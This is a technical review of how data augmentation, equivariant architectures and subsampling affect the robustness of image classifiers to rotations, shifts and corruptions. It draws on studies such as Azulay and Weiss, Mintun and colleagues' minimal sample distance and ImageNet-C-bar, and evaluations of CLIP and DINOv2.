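Augmentation recovers nearly all the accuracy that a network would otherwise lose on rotated images when the training and test images are rotated in the same way. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) trained two small convolutional networks twice each, once on the original images and once on images rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. They tested both versions on upright and rotated images. The networks trained on upright MNIST digits lost about 55 percentage points on rotated ones, while those trained on rotated digits lost only 1 to 2 points on upright ones.

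The upright-trained networks got about 40% of the rotated digits right, four times the rate expected from guessing, partly because a 0 looks much the same at any angle and a 1 or an 8 looks the same upside down. Accuracy dropped more on CIFAR-10 photographs, perhaps because animals and vehicles have fewer such symmetries. The networks trained on rotations needed longer training to recover accuracy, but no extra weights. Test-set accuracy was used to decide when to stop training, which probably makes all the scores slightly too high but can hardly explain a gap of 55 points.

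How much accuracy drops without augmentation also depends on the angle. *S2P-Net* (2026) reports a small convolutional network trained on only 12 unrotated images to recognize four kinds of small object, such as nuts and washers. It correctly classified 89.7% of the 68 test images when they were upright or rotated 30 degrees, but only 19.1% at 180 degrees, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A modest tilt may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even without augmentation.

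### Building rotation into the network

As an alternative to rotating the training images, Quiroga and colleagues tried two changes to the network. One was the spatial transformer network of Jaderberg and colleagues, which puts a small extra network in front of the classifier. The extra network predicts an affine map from the image and uses it to resample the image, so that the classifier can work with one standard orientation. No label gives the correct angle, so the extra network has to learn it from the classification loss.

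A group-equivariant network rotates its filters instead of the training images, applying each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and in their mirror images. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, the filter responses turn with it and move to different filter orientations, but their values stay the same. Taking the maximum over the orientations then removes the dependence on how the picture was turned. This guarantee covers quarter turns and flips, but not rotations in between, such as 30 degrees.

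Neither the spatial transformer nor the group-equivariant networks did noticeably better than an ordinary network with augmentation. The spatial transformer still needed rotated training images, because without them its extra network had no examples of images that needed turning. When trained only on upright images, one of the two group-equivariant networks scored about 10 points higher on rotated images than the other upright-trained networks, possibly because it averages its features over all positions at the end. The other group-equivariant network passes its features to a layer with separate weights for each position, which breaks the symmetry.

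These were small networks on easy datasets, but a much newer comparison gave similar results. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tested 20 models on 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. A rotation-invariant design and a standard network, both trained with an added loss for invariance, tied for the best average accuracy (82.3%) over many kinds of corruption. On rotation alone, the invariant design scored 90.0% and the best standard network scored 88.5%.

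*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes how to make standard transformers equivariant to rotation and reflection, and *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) uses satellite, tissue and microscope images, where no direction is up. Building the symmetry into the network is probably most justified for images like these, and when labelled images are scarce. The rotation-invariant network in *S2P-Net* kept nearly the same accuracy at every angle after training on 12 images. However, the network it was compared with was trained without rotated copies, so the result doesn't show that augmentation would have failed.

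### Shifts of one pixel

A classifier with high average accuracy can still change its prediction when an image shifts slightly. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often moving a test image by one pixel changed the class predicted by networks trained on ImageNet with random crops. When they cropped the test images as in training, the prediction changed in roughly 5 to 14% of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank each image to about 100 pixels and placed it on a larger black background, the rate approached 30% for some networks.

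One cause is subsampling. To save computation, most convolutional networks keep only every second position of a feature map at several stages. Suppose a filter responds with 1 exactly where a cat's ear is and 0 everywhere else. If the network keeps that position, the responses add up to 1, but if the picture moves by one pixel, they add up to 0. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the total subsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 translations.

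The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. If blur spreads the ear's response into 1, 2, 1 over three neighbouring positions, subsampling keeps either the 2 or the two 1s, so the total is 2 wherever the ear lies. But thresholds in neural networks can undo this. If the next step subtracts 1 from each response and sets negative results to zero, the 2 becomes 1 and the two 1s become 0. In networks with this kind of blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction for about 15% of the small images on black. A network with no subsampling at all was perfectly stable on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as an ordinary one, at around 80%, but this approach requires a great deal of computation for larger images.

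Azulay and Weiss argue that random crops teach a network to be stable despite the subsampling only for images that resemble the training set. ImageNet's photographers tend to centre the subject at a size that shows it well. Nearly all the Tibetan terrier images, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for test images with very similar neighbours in the training set, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for unusual images, even with the same cropping as in training.

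They also trained three networks on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one with shrunken copies placed at random on a black background, and one with enlarged and cropped copies. Augmentation stabilised predictions mainly for images resized in the same way as the training copies. So a network can learn to ignore shifts in position for large cats without learning to ignore them for small ones.

*Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations* (Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2022) transforms the feature maps inside the network as well as the images. During training, the method picks a layer at random and shifts, rotates or rescales its maps. The shifts are up to 15 pixels near the input but only 1 pixel in deep layers, where each position summarises a large part of the image. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced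 version of ImageNet with 200 classes. A flip is a change in the predicted class when the image moves by one pixel, turns by one degree or changes slightly in size.

| Method (all with transformed training images) | Accuracy, % | Flips: translation, % | Flips: rotation, % | Flips: scale, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.5 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 22.3 |
| Blur before subsampling | 71.2 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 21.3 |
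| Adaptive subsampling | 70.3 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 27.9 |
| Transformed feature maps | 71.8 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 21.1 |

All four networks had trained on shifted, rotated and rescaled images, yet none was close to stable. Transforming the feature maps removed only about one flip in fifteen on average. Adaptive subsampling, which chooses the grid of kept positions based on the image, did worst. It is proven perfectly stable only for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other, and ordinary photographs don't shift that way.

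### Shifts larger than those in training

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, argues against shrinking an image and adding a black border, because this changes more than the object's position. To vary position alone, Gunasekar centered every CIFAR-10 training and test image in a larger plain frame, then shifted the test images by up to 8 pixels in each direction, a quarter of their width. This produced a 17 by 17 grid of test sets that differed only in the image's position.

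A ResNet-18 trained without augmentation scored 90.9% at the best position on the grid and 81.8% at the worst. A version whose normalisation step does not rely on statistics stored from training scored 91.5% at best and 88.0% at worst. Training that version with mirror flips and random crops that shifted the image by up to 4 pixels raised these scores to 96.0% and 95.6%. This made the network almost fully robust to shifts of 8 pixels, twice the largest shift used in training.

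This is compatible with the earlier finding because Gunasekar kept the size and background of the images constant, while Azulay and Weiss saw learned invariance break down when these varied. The two studies also differed in whether they measured stability or accuracy. A prediction that changes from one wrong class to another counts as unstable but doesn't affect accuracy.

Gunasekar's results also show that the gain is specific to augmentations that shift the image. Networks without convolutions, such as transformers, lost up to 30 to 50% in performance at the worst positions when trained without augmentation. Gunasekar then trained a transformer with many other augmentations, including erasing patches and blending two images, but no translation. Its accuracy on centred images rose from 77.6% to 95.1%, but its robustness to translation did not improve significantly. Adding 4-pixel crops made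 the transformer robust to large shifts as well.

The gains from augmentation don't always extend so far beyond the trained range. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026), a standard model's accuracy peaked inside the trained range of shifts and rotations and fell sharply outside it. The paper instead uses a separate operator to shift or rotate the network's internal representation, which kept accuracy high on most combinations of horizontal and vertical shift that were missing from training. Gunasekar's ResNets lost only about 9 points without any augmentation, so they may have had less left to learn.

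### From one class to another

Software can rotate the images of every class, but variation that arises in the data may reach only the common ones. Suppose the shelter has thousands of cat photographs at every tilt and five photographs of ferrets. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this situation with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each training image once, by a random angle, and removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. They then measured how much a classifier's probabilities $\hat P$ change when an image $x$ turns into a transformed version $x'$:

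$$\mathrm{eKLD} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\hat P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid x')\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The measure is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier. If rotating an image changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence for that image is 0.23.

The classifier was less invariant on images from smaller classes. Showing the small classes more often late in training reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the repeated images still had the same few angles. The trend was the same in another test, where every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of rotated versions differed, so the variety of rotations in a class appears to matter more than the number of distinct characters.

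For rotation, the remedy is to augment every class. For changes that are hard to program, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model to imitate the variation in the whole dataset and apply it to images from classes with few images. On characters of varying stroke thickness, this raised average per-class accuracy from 39.5% to 49.2%, compared with 53.6% when augmenting with the true transformation. On German traffic signs, where the variation includes lighting and background, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 75.2%. The method brought no gain on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues did not try to learn rotation this way.

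Zhou and colleagues left open why invariance transfers so poorly. Perin and Deny (2024) offer a theory in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. In their basic experiment, they trained a network on nine digit classes at eight angles each and on the tenth at every angle except upright. Three kinds of network, including a convolutional one and a transformer, did much worse on the missing upright digits than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

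The theory treats a network with extremely wide layers as a kernel method, which predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. Take two digits, labelled +1 and −1, each at $N$ angles, and leave out one of the $2N$ images. If the similarities are regular enough, the difference between the predicted and the true label is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}$$

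where the $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, $\lambda_N$ belongs to the pattern that alternates between the two digits, and the angle brackets denote an average. The network classifies the missing image correctly if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

The smallest case has a 5 and a 3, each upright and upside down, with the upright 5 missing. Let every image have similarity 1 to itself, $b$ to its own upside-down copy and $a$ to both images of the other digit. The eigenvalues are then $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ (twice) and $\lambda_N = 1-2a+b$.

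| Similarity between digits, a | Similarity to own upside-down copy, b | Error | Prediction (correct label: +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | +0.78 |

In the first row, the network misclassifies the upright 5 as a 3, although it was trained on the 3 both upright and upside down. The prediction depends only on how similar the images are, so it improves if the two digits look less alike or if the 5 looks more like its remaining copy. No separate step infers from the 3s that rotating a digit preserves its label. More angles help for the same reason. Copies only a few degrees from the missing one are nearly identical to it, and when training included them in the experiments, the networks classified the missing copy correctly.

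A network's architecture can compensate for transformations missing from the training data. The theory predicts zero error on a missing translation for a convolutional network that has no subsampling and averages its features over all positions. On missing rotations, such networks had remarkably low but nonzero errors. The theory assumes infinitely wide networks and was tested on digits, so applying it to large models is an extrapolation. Perin and Deny also cite proofs that ensembles of networks trained on perfectly augmented data respect the symmetry even on inputs unlike the training set. Those proofs require the full set of transformations, and the partly observed class lacks some of them by design.

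*Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) tested models on kinds of satellite scene that were absent from their training. All the models were almost invariant to 90-degree rotations, even those trained without rotated copies. This may not be a true counterexample. Aerial photographs have no natural upright direction, so the models had probably already seen roads and roofs at every angle, and new scenes contain much the same parts.

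### Current vision models

Classifiers now often start from models trained on hundreds of millions of photographs or more, such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Even with this much data, their features depend on orientation. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* that CLIP can misclassify objects seen from unusual viewpoints. They attribute this partly to the upright poses that dominate internet photographs. Azulay and Weiss found the same photographer's bias in ImageNet.

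*What DINO saw* (2026) measures how shifting and rotating images affects DINOv2 on segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every part of an image. A linear probe learned the task and was scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions (1 is perfect). The evaluation rotated the features back before scoring them, so the score did not penalize rotation itself. The overlap was 0.762 on ordinary images and 0.760 on shifted ones, but it fell to 0.456 after a quarter turn and 0.476 when images were upside down.

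This pattern resembles the matched and unmatched cases in small networks. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) describes the usual augmentation for Google's vision transformer as random crops and horizontal flips, which imitate shifts but not quarter turns. The paper also finds that the models retain some information about rotation. For images of text, all four model families in the study had this information in their earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, still had it in their final layers.

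Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, compared the features of upright and rotated letters in four image encoders. Similarity fell as the rotation angle increased in all four, most steeply in DINOv2. They also showed pairs of images to chat models released in 2025 and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

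| Model | Photographs, % | Sketches of objects, % | Handwritten characters from 50 scripts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7 | 86.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6 | 52.8 | 56.6 |

Most errors were failures to recognise a rotated copy of an object, and models rarely mistook a different object for a rotated copy. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on recognising familiar objects than on comparing shapes. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on photographs suggests that rotation no longer hinders the best large models much when the object is familiar, although judging whether two images match is a different task from naming what is in one.

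Training on the missing transformation still helps these models. *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026) reports 61.8% accuracy for DINOv2 as released, 68.9% after fine-tuning with crops and colour changes, and 76.5% when the fine-tuning also encouraged rotation-invariant features. For ResNet-50, the figures were 35.9%, 56.2% and 59.7%. The rotation objective added 7.6 points for DINOv2 and 3.5 for ResNet-50, so DINOv2's better pretraining had not made it redundant.

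## Does geometric augmentation help against blur, noise and other corruptions?

None of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C rotates or shifts a whole picture, so a network trained only on geometrically transformed copies has seen none of them. Some of the benefit of geometric augmentation still carries over. Mintun and colleagues show this in a small experiment on motion blur, the streaking that appears when a camera moves during the exposure. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of augmentation, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. The networks trained with geometric augmentations did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained with photometric augmentations did no better.

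### Overlaid copies make a blur

The explanation lies in how the experiment applied the augmentations. It followed AugMix, which does not show the network a rotated or shifted copy by itself but overlays several copies:

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,t_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and each $t_i$ is a chain of one to three random operations. The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

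Take a row of five pixels, all black except for one with brightness 90, and average three copies of it with equal weights.

| Copy | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Shifted one pixel to the left | 0, 90, 0, 0, 0 |
| Not shifted | 0, 0, 90, 0, 0 |
| Shifted one pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0, 90, 0 |
| Average of the three | 0, 30, 30, 30, 0 |

The bright point has become a streak three pixels long. Each new pixel is the average of an old pixel and its two neighbours, $(x_{i-1} + x_i + x_{i+1})/3$, which is also the formula for a three-pixel horizontal motion blur. The match is less exact in practice because the weights are unequal and larger shifts leave separate ghost images instead of a smooth streak.

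Overlaying photometric copies cannot produce a streak. A photometric operation changes brightness values according to one curve for the whole picture, and the average of several curves is another curve. If three copies set the bright pixel to 60, 90 and 120 and leave black unchanged, their average is the original row, with the bright pixel at 90 and the rest black.

This also means that a rotated training copy shown by itself should do little against blur, apart from the slight smoothing that interpolation causes. An ImageNet comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues supports this. One of their networks trained on AugMix's operations without overlaying the results. The table gives corruption errors as percentages of AlexNet's.

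| Training | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84 | 80 | 82 | 79 |
| AugMix's operations, not overlaid | 82 | 81 | 80 | 70 |
| AugMix | 66 | 66 | 70 | 65 |

Without overlaying, the operations helped against noise but hardly at all against blur. AugMix reduced all three blur errors by at least 10 points more. It also adds a consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for copies of the same image, so the overlay accounts for only part of that reduction. Hendrycks and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C. The average error over all corruptions fell from 26.9% with standard training to 17.0% with random operations, 13.1% when they also overlaid the copies, and 11.2% with the consistency loss added. Most of this gain came from the random operations, which include photometric ones.

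### Measuring how similar two transformations are

It's easy to see after the fact that shifted copies resemble a blur. To test whether such resemblance predicts errors in general, Mintun and colleagues needed to measure it. Comparing pixels would not work, since two noisy versions of a photograph can differ at nearly every pixel and still look alike. They used the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation. This layer turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\hat f(x)$, and the features of a transformation $t$ are the average change it makes to them:

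$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\bigr]$$

They averaged over 100 images. Two transformations are similar if the distance between their feature lists is small.

An augmentation scheme draws a new transformation each time, and a corruption also varies, for example in where the noise falls. Each is therefore a cloud of points in the feature space. One could measure the distance between the centres of the two clouds, which is a simple form of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Mintun and colleagues propose the minimal sample distance (MSD) instead:

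$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \bigl\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \bigr\|$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $p_c$ is the corruption, and $\mathbb{A}$ is a finite sample of transformations from the scheme (100,000 in their calculations). The MSD is the distance from the average corruption to the nearest augmentation in the sample, however rare that augmentation is.

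Suppose there are only two features, with impulse noise (random black and white pixels) at (4, 0) and motion blur at (0, 4). Three augmentation schemes then compare as follows.

| Augmentation scheme | Centre of the scheme | Distance from centre to impulse noise | MSD to impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half impulse noise, half motion blur | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| 1% impulse noise, 99% motion blur | (0.04, 3.96) | 5.60 | 0 |
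| Always a transformation halfway between them | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The distance between centres rates the scheme that never produces impulse noise as highly as the one that produces it in half of images, and higher than the one that produces it in 1% of images. The MSD ranks them in the opposite order.

Experiments favour the MSD over the distance between centres. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the centres grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. They attribute this to neural networks' ability to memorise rare examples. The distance between centres is also a poor target to minimise, because it is smallest for a scheme that imitates one corruption and nothing else, and such a scheme is unlikely to help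 with any other corruption.

### 512 augmentation schemes

For a broader test, they took nine common operations. Five are geometric, namely rotation, horizontal and vertical shearing, and horizontal and vertical translation. The other four are photometric, namely solarize (invert the bright pixels), equalize (even out the distribution of brightness values), autocontrast (stretch the brightness values to the full range) and posterize (reduce the number of brightness levels). They turned each of the $2^9 = 512$ subsets of these operations into an augmentation scheme that applied its operations in sequence or overlaid the results. They then trained a network with each scheme and compared the network's error on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C with the scheme's MSD to that corruption.

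The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger error and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90), motion blur (0.86), defocus blur (0.83) and elastic distortion (0.77). The three exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the correlation is low for brightness because it is a single statistic that varies a lot between ordinary images, so the features may represent it poorly.

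Individual operations had the effects their appearance suggests. Schemes with horizontal translation were much closer to motion blur than schemes without it, and had lower errors on it. Schemes with solarize were likewise closer to impulse noise and had lower errors on it, probably because both solarize and impulse noise put bright pixels into the image. Translation barely changed the distance to impulse noise, nor did solarize much change the distance to motion blur. Whether geometric augmentation helps therefore depends on the corruption, and a photometric operation can be the better choice against noise.

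A correlation across schemes leaves open another explanation. Larger subsets produce more varied images, which makes a close match likelier but could also help for unrelated reasons. A further experiment deals with much of this by fixing the number of transformations. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by their distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained only on a fixed subset (without the consistency loss):

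- About 1,000 randomly chosen transformations did as well as the full method, which would normally produce some 5 million different ones.
- With the closest transformations, about 100 were enough to do better than the full method, though the gain levelled off at around 1 point.
- Choosing the most distant transformations cost around 5 points.

Training the network only on the closest transformations was only slightly better than including them occasionally among many others. This small gain is as informative as the loss from the most distant transformations.

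Training images may need to match the strength of the corruption in the test images as well as its kind. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varied the amount of corruption in both the training and the test images. At each test amount, accuracy was highest when the training images had about the same amount. Each network was trained at a single level of corruption, so this result does not conflict with the finding that occasional close matches to the test corruption are enough.

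### A test built from dissimilar corruptions

If the gains on ImageNet-C come from similarity between the augmentations and the corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 image filters and noise patterns from online collections, each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable to a person. They then sampled 100,000 possible benchmarks of ten corruptions each. They kept only candidates on which a network with default augmentation had an average error within 1 point of its average error on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the search would probably have picked the most severe distortions, which also tend to be the furthest from ImageNet-C.

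They measured how far each new corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. Here they did use the distance between centres, because they were comparing single corruptions rather than broad mixtures. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance became the benchmark. They include a checkerboard that covers parts of the image, patterns of concentric waves, sparkles, and the rippling light seen through water. A parallel procedure produced CIFAR-10-C-bar, with a partly different list of corruptions. The researchers fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they could not have chosen corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

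They then compared several methods, including three well-known ones. AutoAugment applies combinations of operations that an automated search found to work well on clean images. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to a square patch of the image. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over corruptions without dividing by AlexNet's error rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
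|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation only | 58.1 | 57.7 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 17.0 | 23.8 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian each reduced error on ImageNet-C by about 9 points. On a new benchmark of corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced error by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by 1.1. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, AugMix retained about 70% of its gain and Patch Gaussian a third. Every augmentation method in the study had a higher error on the new benchmark than on the old one. A combination of AugMix and DeepAugment (which distorts images by passing them through an altered image-to-image network) had the lowest error on both ImageNet benchmarks, but its error still rose from 41.0% on the old one to 48.3% on the new one.

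The augmentations seem to help more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-C-bar, and the newer corruptions do not appear to be harder for robust networks in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as their design or a very large training set. Three of them had lower errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had errors at most 1.1 points higher.

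The gains vary widely between corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, Patch Gaussian cut the error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0%. Its average error over the other nine corruptions was 25.5%, against 25.4% for default augmentation, so its whole gain came from a kind of noise. It raised the error on chromatic aberration (colour fringes like those from a cheap lens) from 42.9% to 59.5%. AugMix's average error over the same nine corruptions was 16.7%. It halved the error on circular motion blur, from 11.8% to 5.9%, as one might expect from a method that overlays rotated copies, but it did not reduce the error on brown noise.

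The gains are similarly uneven on ImageNet-C-bar. AutoAugment's advantage there came almost entirely from blue noise and the checkerboard. Without those two corruptions, its error would be 57.3%, against 57.4% for the baseline. AutoAugment was also the only method to do well on the checkerboard, perhaps because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the training images, such as the blank corners and edges usually considered a defect of software rotation. A benchmark with a slightly different list of corruptions could rank the methods differently.

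### Reasons for optimism, and limits of the measure

Mintun and colleagues find that a network generalises among transformations that look alike, so augmenting with one simple operation may protect against many complicated corruptions, including unforeseen ones. Adding operations that don't resemble a given corruption also does little harm, provided that a similar one remains in the mixture. Together these findings suggest using broad mixtures. If the next corruption is unknown, a broad scheme is more likely to produce something close to it, though each close match appears less often. In the results above, the narrow method (Patch Gaussian) lost most of its gain on the new corruptions, and the broader methods lost less.

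They compare augmentations to training examples and corruptions to test examples. Seen this way, the datasets are tiny, with around ten basic operations for training and 15 corruptions for testing, so a method can easily overfit. A separate validation set usually guards against this. ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions for tuning, but they resemble the 15 in the test, so the test results of a method tuned on them don't show whether it can handle dissimilar corruptions.

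The MSD and the feature space behind it have limits:

- The feature space placed blue noise far from the ImageNet-C corruptions when Mintun and colleagues compared the centres, although blue noise is much like impulse noise with dark pixels in place of bright ones. This weakens the claim that the new corruptions are all dissimilar, and it was the corruption on which the augmentations helped most.
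- The MSD does not explain every method. Training on images repainted in the style of artworks also lost some of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar, although such pictures resemble none of the corruptions in either benchmark. Mintun and colleagues suspect that this training mainly helps against fine-grained corruptions, of which the new benchmark has fewer.
- To calculate the MSD, one needs examples of the corruption. A developer who has them could train on them directly. The measure is therefore better suited to explaining a good benchmark score than to predicting how a classifier will handle something nobody anticipated, and Mintun and colleagues did not test it on real-world data.

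A better feature space might fix some of these failures, although replacing the feature extractor with VGG-19 left the pattern much the same and made the result for brightness even worse (0.08). A natural replacement would be DreamSim, one of the newer measures of visual similarity trained on people's judgements. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes it as the current state of the art.

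### Later tests

Augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), but some researchers are now more wary of augmentations that closely resemble the changes used in testing. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes a classifier that must handle images taken from further away or in different light. Its developers trained one version with a full set of augmentations and another without those that overlapped with these two changes. They based their conclusions about robustness on the second version, although the first did better on clean images. They also acknowledge that the blur and noise they kept in training may have contributed to the results.

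In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested many augmentation methods on both the original and the dissimilar corruptions. They trained all their networks with random crops and flips. The table shows how many points of accuracy each further method added.

| Added method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Tiny ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet-C-bar |
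|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.0 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 15.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Random erasing | 1.3 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Random erasing and noise | 13.5 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 3.1 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

AugMix and TrivialAugment, which applies randomly selected operations from AutoAugment's set, again gained less on the dissimilar corruptions than on the original ones. The gains were somewhat smaller on CIFAR-10 and much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where AugMix kept only about a quarter of its gain. Adding noise to random erasing on CIFAR-10 improved results by 12 points on the original corruptions and 3 on the dissimilar ones, much like the result for Patch Gaussian. These figures are the best of three runs, so differences of about a point mean little.

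Random erasing blanks out part of an image, Mixup blends two training images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another. On CIFAR-10, these methods helped far more on the dissimilar corruptions than on the original ones. Similarity between augmentations and corruptions may explain this too, since CIFAR-10-C-bar includes checkerboards and lines that cover part of the image. The new benchmark was designed to be dissimilar to ImageNet-C, but its corruptions may still resemble some augmentations, and a method may do well on it for that reason.

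### Closeness to the original image

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a rival account, in which the important distance is to the original image and not to the corruption. If many augmented copies differ only slightly from their originals, training keeps the loss low in a small neighbourhood around each image. Yoo and Yoon argue that the loss then also stays low when the network's weights change slightly, a condition called a flat minimum. From this they derive an upper limit on the error under any shift:

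$$\text{error on shifted data} \;<\; \text{training loss} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{T}) + \text{complexity term}$$

Here $\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{T})$ measures how far the test distribution $\mathcal{T}$ is from the original training distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The complexity term shrinks as the augmented copies fill a wider neighbourhood.

Their best evidence comes from DeepAugment. It lowered the error on corrupted images by 12.7 points on ImageNet, where it produces many copies close to the original, but raised it by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, where it produces almost none. A method that changes an image's style produced hardly any close copies on either dataset and increased the error on both.

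However, having more close copies did not reliably bring a larger gain. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix's copies were within a small distance of the original, against about 0.1% for PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterns. PixMix nevertheless reduced the corruption error by 23.9 points and AugMix by 16.4. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost the same share of close copies, but AugMix lowered the error by only 0.03 points. (Mintun and colleagues, with a larger network, found a gain of 8.9 points for AugMix, and Yoo and Yoon ran their ImageNet experiment only once.)

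The theory also fits geometric augmentation poorly. It assumes that copies can fall anywhere in a small ball around the image. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, but a rotation followed by a shift has only three adjustable ones, so the copies cover almost none of the ball. The only term in the bound that depends on the corruption is $\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{T})$, which augmentation does not change. The bound therefore cannot explain why shifted copies help against motion blur more than against brightness. Copies may still need to be close to the original to help at all, with their similarity to a corruption determining whether they help against it.

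### When the training images already contain blur

Similarity between training and test images is harder to control when the training images come from the open web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge web-scraped collection used to train many current vision models, and easily found photographs with blur, noise and compression like those in ImageNet-C. These corruptions are therefore not new to a model trained on LAION, and a high score on ImageNet-C may mean that the model generalises well or only that it saw similar corruptions in training.

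Li and colleagues therefore made six more artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They compared each benchmark with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for the new benchmark. They also take the models' lower accuracy on the new distortions as a sign that these are less familiar, but this argument is weaker because they set the strengths so that the hardest level reduced either people or a standard vision transformer to guessing. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two benchmarks.

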